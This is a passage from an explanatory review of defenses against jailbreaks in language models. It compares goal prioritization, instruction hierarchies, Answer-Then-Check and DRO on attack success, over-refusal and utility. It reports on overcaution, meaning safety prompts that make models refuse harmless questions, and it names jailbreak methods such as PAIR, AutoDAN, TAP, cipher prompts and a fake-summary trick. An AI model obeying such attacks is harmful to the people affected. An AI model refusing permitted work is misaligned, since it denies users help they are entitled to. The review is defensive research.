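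The better a model follows whichever ranking it is given, the more harm the wrong ranking can do. For a developer who wants only the safe behavior, leaving out the helpfulness-first answers seems worthwhile. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) by one to three points, and it avoids training the model on any harmful answers.

### Ranking who gives the instruction

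A developer who wants a model to obey priorities has to control who can set them, so OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools such as web searches. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted, or refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

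Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, and robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%, though the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The gain is notable because, as they point out, many jailbreaks don't contradict anything in the system message. A hierarchy of sources protects whatever the developer has written, whether or not that includes a safety rule, so it is different from ranking safety above helpfulness.

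Later work at OpenAI, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), made the training adversarial. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages and revised them against GPT-5-Mini while GPT-5-Mini trained. Simple programs graded the answers, for instance by checking whether the model had revealed a secret PIN. Some tasks penalized needless refusals, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training tasks again contained no jailbreaks for harmful content. Other groups are extending the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, describes a hierarchy with five levels and a loss that depends on how serious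 a violation is.

OpenAI also publishes a priority order in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, but it resolves the conflict differently. The model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer kind of answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy has a level of authority. Safety comes first within a limited set of hard rules that nobody can override, such as the rule against helping to make a bomb. Many other protections are defaults that a user or developer can change. For example, a user's request for a roast generally overrides the default policy against abuse.

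### Checking the answer instead of the question

In the ablations, written reasoning mattered more than opposed rankings, and some later defenses train the reasoning directly. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model assesses the request in its internal thoughts before drafting anything. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, argue that this is often too early, because an attacker can hide the intent of a question more easily than the harm in its answer. In their method, Answer-Then-Check, the model writes a hidden summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give, checks the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses.

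Chua and colleagues' measurements offer some support for Answer-Then-Check. Under PAIR attacks, the harm signal returned only once the model was writing its answer, and Answer-Then-Check gives the model a chance to act on that signal.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 Answer-Then-Check examples. They compared the results with other defenses on PAIR prompts developed against a different model and on prompts that use persuasion. They tested only the prompt version of goal prioritization, and on much larger models. It lowered the average attack success rate from 57% to 21% on GPT-4.1 and from 65% to 20% on DeepSeek-V3. With Answer-Then-Check, the rate was about 7%, and less than 1% after further reinforcement learning.

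The comparison gives Answer-Then-Check an advantage, since its training data included thousands of examples of both attacks. It also doesn't test goal prioritization as a training method. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen without their added PAIR, persuasion and GPTFuzzer examples, average ASR over a wider set of tests rose from 10.5% to 24.5%. That was still lower than the 35.1% from ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of examples from the same source, so the format does help.

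They tested the order of reasoning more closely with their own version of Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model reasons about safety policies before answering. They trained this version on the same queries, but it checked the request instead of a draft. Its ASR was about 10%, against 7% for Answer-Then-Check. Drafting first seems to help a little, but a model trained to reason about safety before replying already had most of the benefit.

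The check failed in 8% of cases under the PAIR prompts, with Llama writing a harmful summary and then judging it safe. Attackers can also target the format. When Cao and colleagues added a fake, empty summary to the end of the PAIR prompts, ASR rose from about 10% to 22%. Like training on both rankings, the basic method teaches a model to produce harmful text, in this case in a summary that the developer has to hide. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded safe summaries largely removed that problem, raising the summaries' average safety score from 0.79 to 0.995 out of 1.

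## Later tests and the cost to harmless requests

Attack success rate alone can't show whether a defense is good, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. The most common side effect of a defense is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it contains alarming words. A defense can also make the model's answers worse. Goal prioritization has caused both problems, to degrees that vary a great deal between models.

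### Costs in the original study

Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions written to look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. ChatGPT judged whether each response was a refusal. Averaged over seven models, the defensive prompt raised the refusal rate from 23.9% to 36.3%, while Self-Reminder raised it to 51.4%.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. ChatGPT's refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 24.0%, while Vicuna-13B's rose from 8.4% to 38.4%. GPT-4 was the only model that refused more with goal prioritization (24.0%) than with Self-Reminder (20.4%). Vicuna-7B, which the defense protected least, refused less often with it than without it.

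The two Llama 2 chat models refused more than half of the safe questions, up from about 36%. This happened even with a separate prompt written for Llama, which seemed to have trouble understanding the default one. The Llama version includes instructions not to be overly conservative and to judge the whole query instead of individual words.

To measure general ability, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on two small sets of ordinary questions. On the set of 80, goal prioritization lowered GPT-4's own win rate from 96.3% to 92.5% and ChatGPT's from 96.3% to 87.5%. Win rates fell much more for small models, from 83.8% to 63.8% for Llama2-7B-chat and from 72.5% to 50.0% for Vicuna-7B. On the other set, of 100 questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's win rate did not fall.

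Part of the loss may come from shorter answers. Llama2-7B-chat's average answer to the 80 questions fell from 522 words to 231, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this affected GPT-4's verdicts. Vicuna-13B's win rate on the same questions also varied with the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points across seven variants, though some of that variation is chance because there were only 80 questions.

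### Recognizing harm or refusing more often

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested on eight open chat models whether a safety prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or simply makes it refuse more of both. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions in matched pairs. One question might ask how to construct a false narrative, and the other how to construct a sturdy bridge.

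They then compared the models' hidden states at the last token of the input, with and without three general safety prompts. The states for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. It moved both groups in similar directions, usually toward refusal.

The effect of a safety prompt on harmless requests depends on how cautious the model already is. Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so its official prompt could not reduce that further, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 21%. With the same prompt, one version of Mistral went from complying with 27% of the harmful questions to none, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 2%.

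The result applies only partly to goal prioritization. None of the three prompts ranks goals or asks for a written assessment, and Zheng and colleagues measured the hidden states before the model had written anything, so internal thoughts might still help a model notice harm it would otherwise miss. The questions were also plainly worded, and the models could already tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. That left little room for improvement, whereas jailbreaks that disguise a request leave more.

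But the trade-off between safety and needless refusals isn't fixed. Zheng and colleagues developed a method called DRO, which replaces the words of the safety prompt with trainable numbers and adjusts them to push harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Starting from the Llama 2 prompt, DRO lowered compliance with harmful AdvBench requests from 10.3% to 1.4% without reducing general performance. Unlike goal prioritization, it requires access to the model's internals.

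### Retests with other attacks

*AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with the original study, retested goal prioritization on a later version of Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful instructions from HarmBench. One of the attacks was AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts by repeated mutation and selection. Goal prioritization lowered its success rate from 92% to 74%, again doing better than Self-Reminder (84%) and also beating DRO (82%), but most AutoDAN attacks still succeeded. It lowered the success rate of requests written in cipher from 33.8% to 10.6%.

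*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) tested the defense on GPT-4 against attacks spread over several messages. The defense lowered the attacks' success rate on some tasks and made little difference on others.

*SoK*, by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the fullest retest. It compares 16 defenses inside a simple AI agent, with either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3.5-4B writing the final response. The jailbreak tests used Llama and ran nine attacks, each on 50 harmful requests. The other outcomes were measured on XSTest, which has safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. The utility score is the average of a language model's ratings of relevance, quality and helpfulness on the safe questions.

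| Model and measure | No defense | Goal prioritization | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: ASR, nine attacks | 34.00% | 6.22% | 6.44% |
| Llama: ASR, plain unsafe questions | 2.51% | 0.00% | 2.01% |
| Llama: over-refusal | 8.0% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama: utility | 76.00% | 63.16% | 75.27% |
| Qwen: ASR, plain unsafe questions | 3.67% | 2.69% | 1.01% |
| Qwen: over-refusal | 2.4% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
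| Qwen: utility | 76.35% | 69.55% | 81.62% |

On Llama, goal prioritization and Self-Reminder each cut successful jailbreaks by about four-fifths and differed by only one response out of 450, but they had different weak points. AutoDAN succeeded 10% of the time against goal prioritization and 20% against Self-Reminder. CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, succeeded 4% and 18% of the time, respectively. TAP, which searches a tree of reworded prompts, did better against goal prioritization (14%) than against Self-Reminder (6%). With 50 requests per attack, the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

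Goal prioritization does worse on the utility scores. Refusing a safe question lowers the score, but Self-Reminder caused more refusals on Llama and lost almost no utility. Much of goal prioritization's loss must therefore come from the answers the model did give. The rating for response quality alone fell from 67.9% to 49.4%. The answers may have been shortened, as Zhang and colleagues saw in small models, but Mia and colleagues don't give a cause.

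On Qwen, Self-Reminder did better on all three measures in the table. Qwen3.5-4B already reasons in writing before it answers, so telling it to write internal thoughts may add little, though this explanation is a guess. The Qwen figures cover plain unsafe questions, not jailbreaks.

The long prompt also raised average token use per query, from 298 to 1,035 on Llama and from 2,286 to 2,952 on Qwen. Llama's total response time rose only slightly, from 13.6 to 14.3 seconds.

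Other defenses in the same test show that a low ASR doesn't have to come with more refusals. SafeProbing, which checks for signs of harm inside the model while it generates a response, had an average ASR of 5.11% on Llama. Its over-refusal rate was 6.4%, slightly below that of the undefended model, and its utility was 74.61%. Like DRO, though, it requires access to the model's internals.

### A benchmark with much worse results

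*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reported less favorable results. The first author, Tong Zhang of Fudan University, had no part in the original study. The group tested 11 defenses on six open models, including goal prioritization, which it called "PriorityGoal". It measured safety by the share of plain unsafe XSTest questions that a model failed to refuse, so it did not test the defense against the jailbreaks it was designed to stop.

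With goal prioritization, the share of unsafe questions that models accepted fell from 18.1% to 7.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 28.0% to 10.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 31.5% to 7.5% for Phi-3.5-mini. It barely changed for Gemma-2-9B (11.1% to 11.5%), but rose from 15.0% to 18.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 7.5% to 25.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The three models that the defense made safer also refused more safe questions. Full refusals on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 20.9% on DeepSeek, from 0.8% to 16.4% on Phi and from 0.4% to 6.0% on Mistral. They fell slightly on Gemma and Qwen2, where the defense did not improve safety. This fits Zheng and colleagues' account, in which a safety prompt mainly changes how readily a model refuses. The tradeoff was still good on Mistral, where acceptance of unsafe questions fell by about 17 percentage points and needless refusals rose by about 6. On DeepSeek, needless refusals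 rose by more than unsafe acceptances fell.

The extra refusals mainly affect people whose harmless questions sound dangerous, and ordinary users would see few of them. On questions from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries, the full refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on DeepSeek and fell slightly on Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen2.

The losses in general ability were much larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.08 and Qwen2's from 0.80 to 0.02, while Mistral's fell only from 0.55 to 0.48. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama's score fell from 0.53 to 0.07 in health, from 0.31 to 0.09 in law and from 0.48 to 0.11 in mathematics. Self-Reminder also lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy, from 0.81 to 0.48.

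Tong Zhang and colleagues don't explain the collapse, and their case studies don't show it. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because Qwen2 fully refused only 1.2% of the Open Assistant questions. Truncated answers are also an unlikely cause, since Qwen2's responses to those questions were about as long as before.

One possible cause is the answer format. An automatic grader that checks only a certain place for the answer could miss one that follows a block of internal thoughts. The MMLU-Pro scores fit this guess, since they are close to the 0.1 that random choice among ten options would give. Another possible cause is that the models wrote a one-line safety assessment and then answered without working through the problem. That would be a real loss of ability, though it would probably leave more than 2% of Qwen2's answers correct.

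Even a formatting failure can matter to users. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted answers in the wrong format as failures because the model had not followed its instructions. They did not test goal prioritization, but they found utility losses of up to 29% with seven other defenses, including Self-Reminder. But if the format did cause the GSM8K collapse, a developer could avoid much of it by removing the thoughts before passing on the final response.

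### Why the Llama results conflict

Mia and colleagues found that goal prioritization stopped Llama-3.1-8B from giving any harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe questions, but Tong Zhang and colleagues found that a model of the same name still accepted a quarter of them with the defense in place.

A difference in model version probably isn't the reason. Mia and colleagues specify the Instruct version, while the other paper gives only "Meta-Llama-3.1-8B", which is also the name of the base model. But that paper describes all six of its models as instruction-tuned, and its undefended Llama refused 92.5% of the unsafe questions, which would be surprising for a base model.

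The papers' different definitions of success could explain more. Mia and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if it gave meaningful help, such as specific methods or instructions. Tong Zhang and colleagues counted every unsafe question that the model failed to reject, so even a confused or irrelevant reply counted as acceptance. If the defense made Llama produce badly formed responses, it could raise the acceptance rate and ruin the mathematics scores without making the model more dangerous. The paper doesn't include the responses needed to check this.

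The prompt is the other likely source of the difference. Both groups seem to have used one of roughly the original length, since it added about 740 tokens per query to Llama in each study, but the wording may have differed. The Tsinghua group had found that Llama models needed their own version, so the defense might do worse with the default prompt. Mia and colleagues also ran Llama inside an agent, so the surrounding software differed too.

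In Mia and colleagues' test, Llama still gave mostly relevant answers with the defense, scoring 86.8% for relevance compared with 94.9% without it. So goal prioritization does not always cause the near-total collapse seen in the July study when used on this model. But the July result does show that a developer can install the defense, see fewer successful jailbreaks, and fail to notice that the model no longer gives useful answers.

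### When the cost may be worth paying

Defenders of such methods can reply that a needless refusal is usually an annoyance, while a harmful answer can do severe damage. Tong Zhang and colleagues accept this reasoning for high-stakes uses, but they apply it to Self-Defend, a stricter defense than goal prioritization. With Self-Defend, Mistral accepted only 1% of unsafe questions but fully refused 80.8% of the safe ones in XSTest. The group also notes that refusals can hurt people who need medical, legal or mental-health information and have nowhere else to ask.

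Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how common attacks are. In Mia and colleagues' Llama tests, goal prioritization prevented about 28 harmful answers per 100 jailbreak attempts and added about 10 refusals per 100 harmless but alarming questions. If a service receives 100 such questions for every jailbreak attempt, it would needlessly refuse roughly 35 of them for each harmful answer prevented. That could be justified to keep someone from getting help with a weapon, but not to block a crude joke. The true number of needless refusals per harmful answer prevented may be higher, because a blocked attacker can try again with another prompt.

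The other reply is that developers can avoid much of the loss of helpfulness by training the model, which Zhang and colleagues recommend where possible. On the same two sets of ordinary questions, their trained Llama2-13B had win rates of 79.0% and 85.0%, compared with 80.0% and 85.0% after plain supervised fine-tuning. Llama2-7B lost four points on one set and about one on the other. These losses are far smaller than those the prompt caused in small models, but the group reported no XSTest results for the trained models, so it is unclear whether training also avoids over-refusal.

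Related methods give some reason to expect that fine-tuning can defend a model while limiting refusals of harmless requests. Mai and colleagues found the best overall balance of safety, utility and over-refusal in defenses that fine-tune the model. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* describes a method that trains a model to state the user's intent before answering, using 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The trained models kept their general ability and refused fewer harmless requests than models with competing defenses. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR attacks succeeded 19% of the time after this training, compared with 32% when a prompt asked the model to analyze intent and 88% with no defense.
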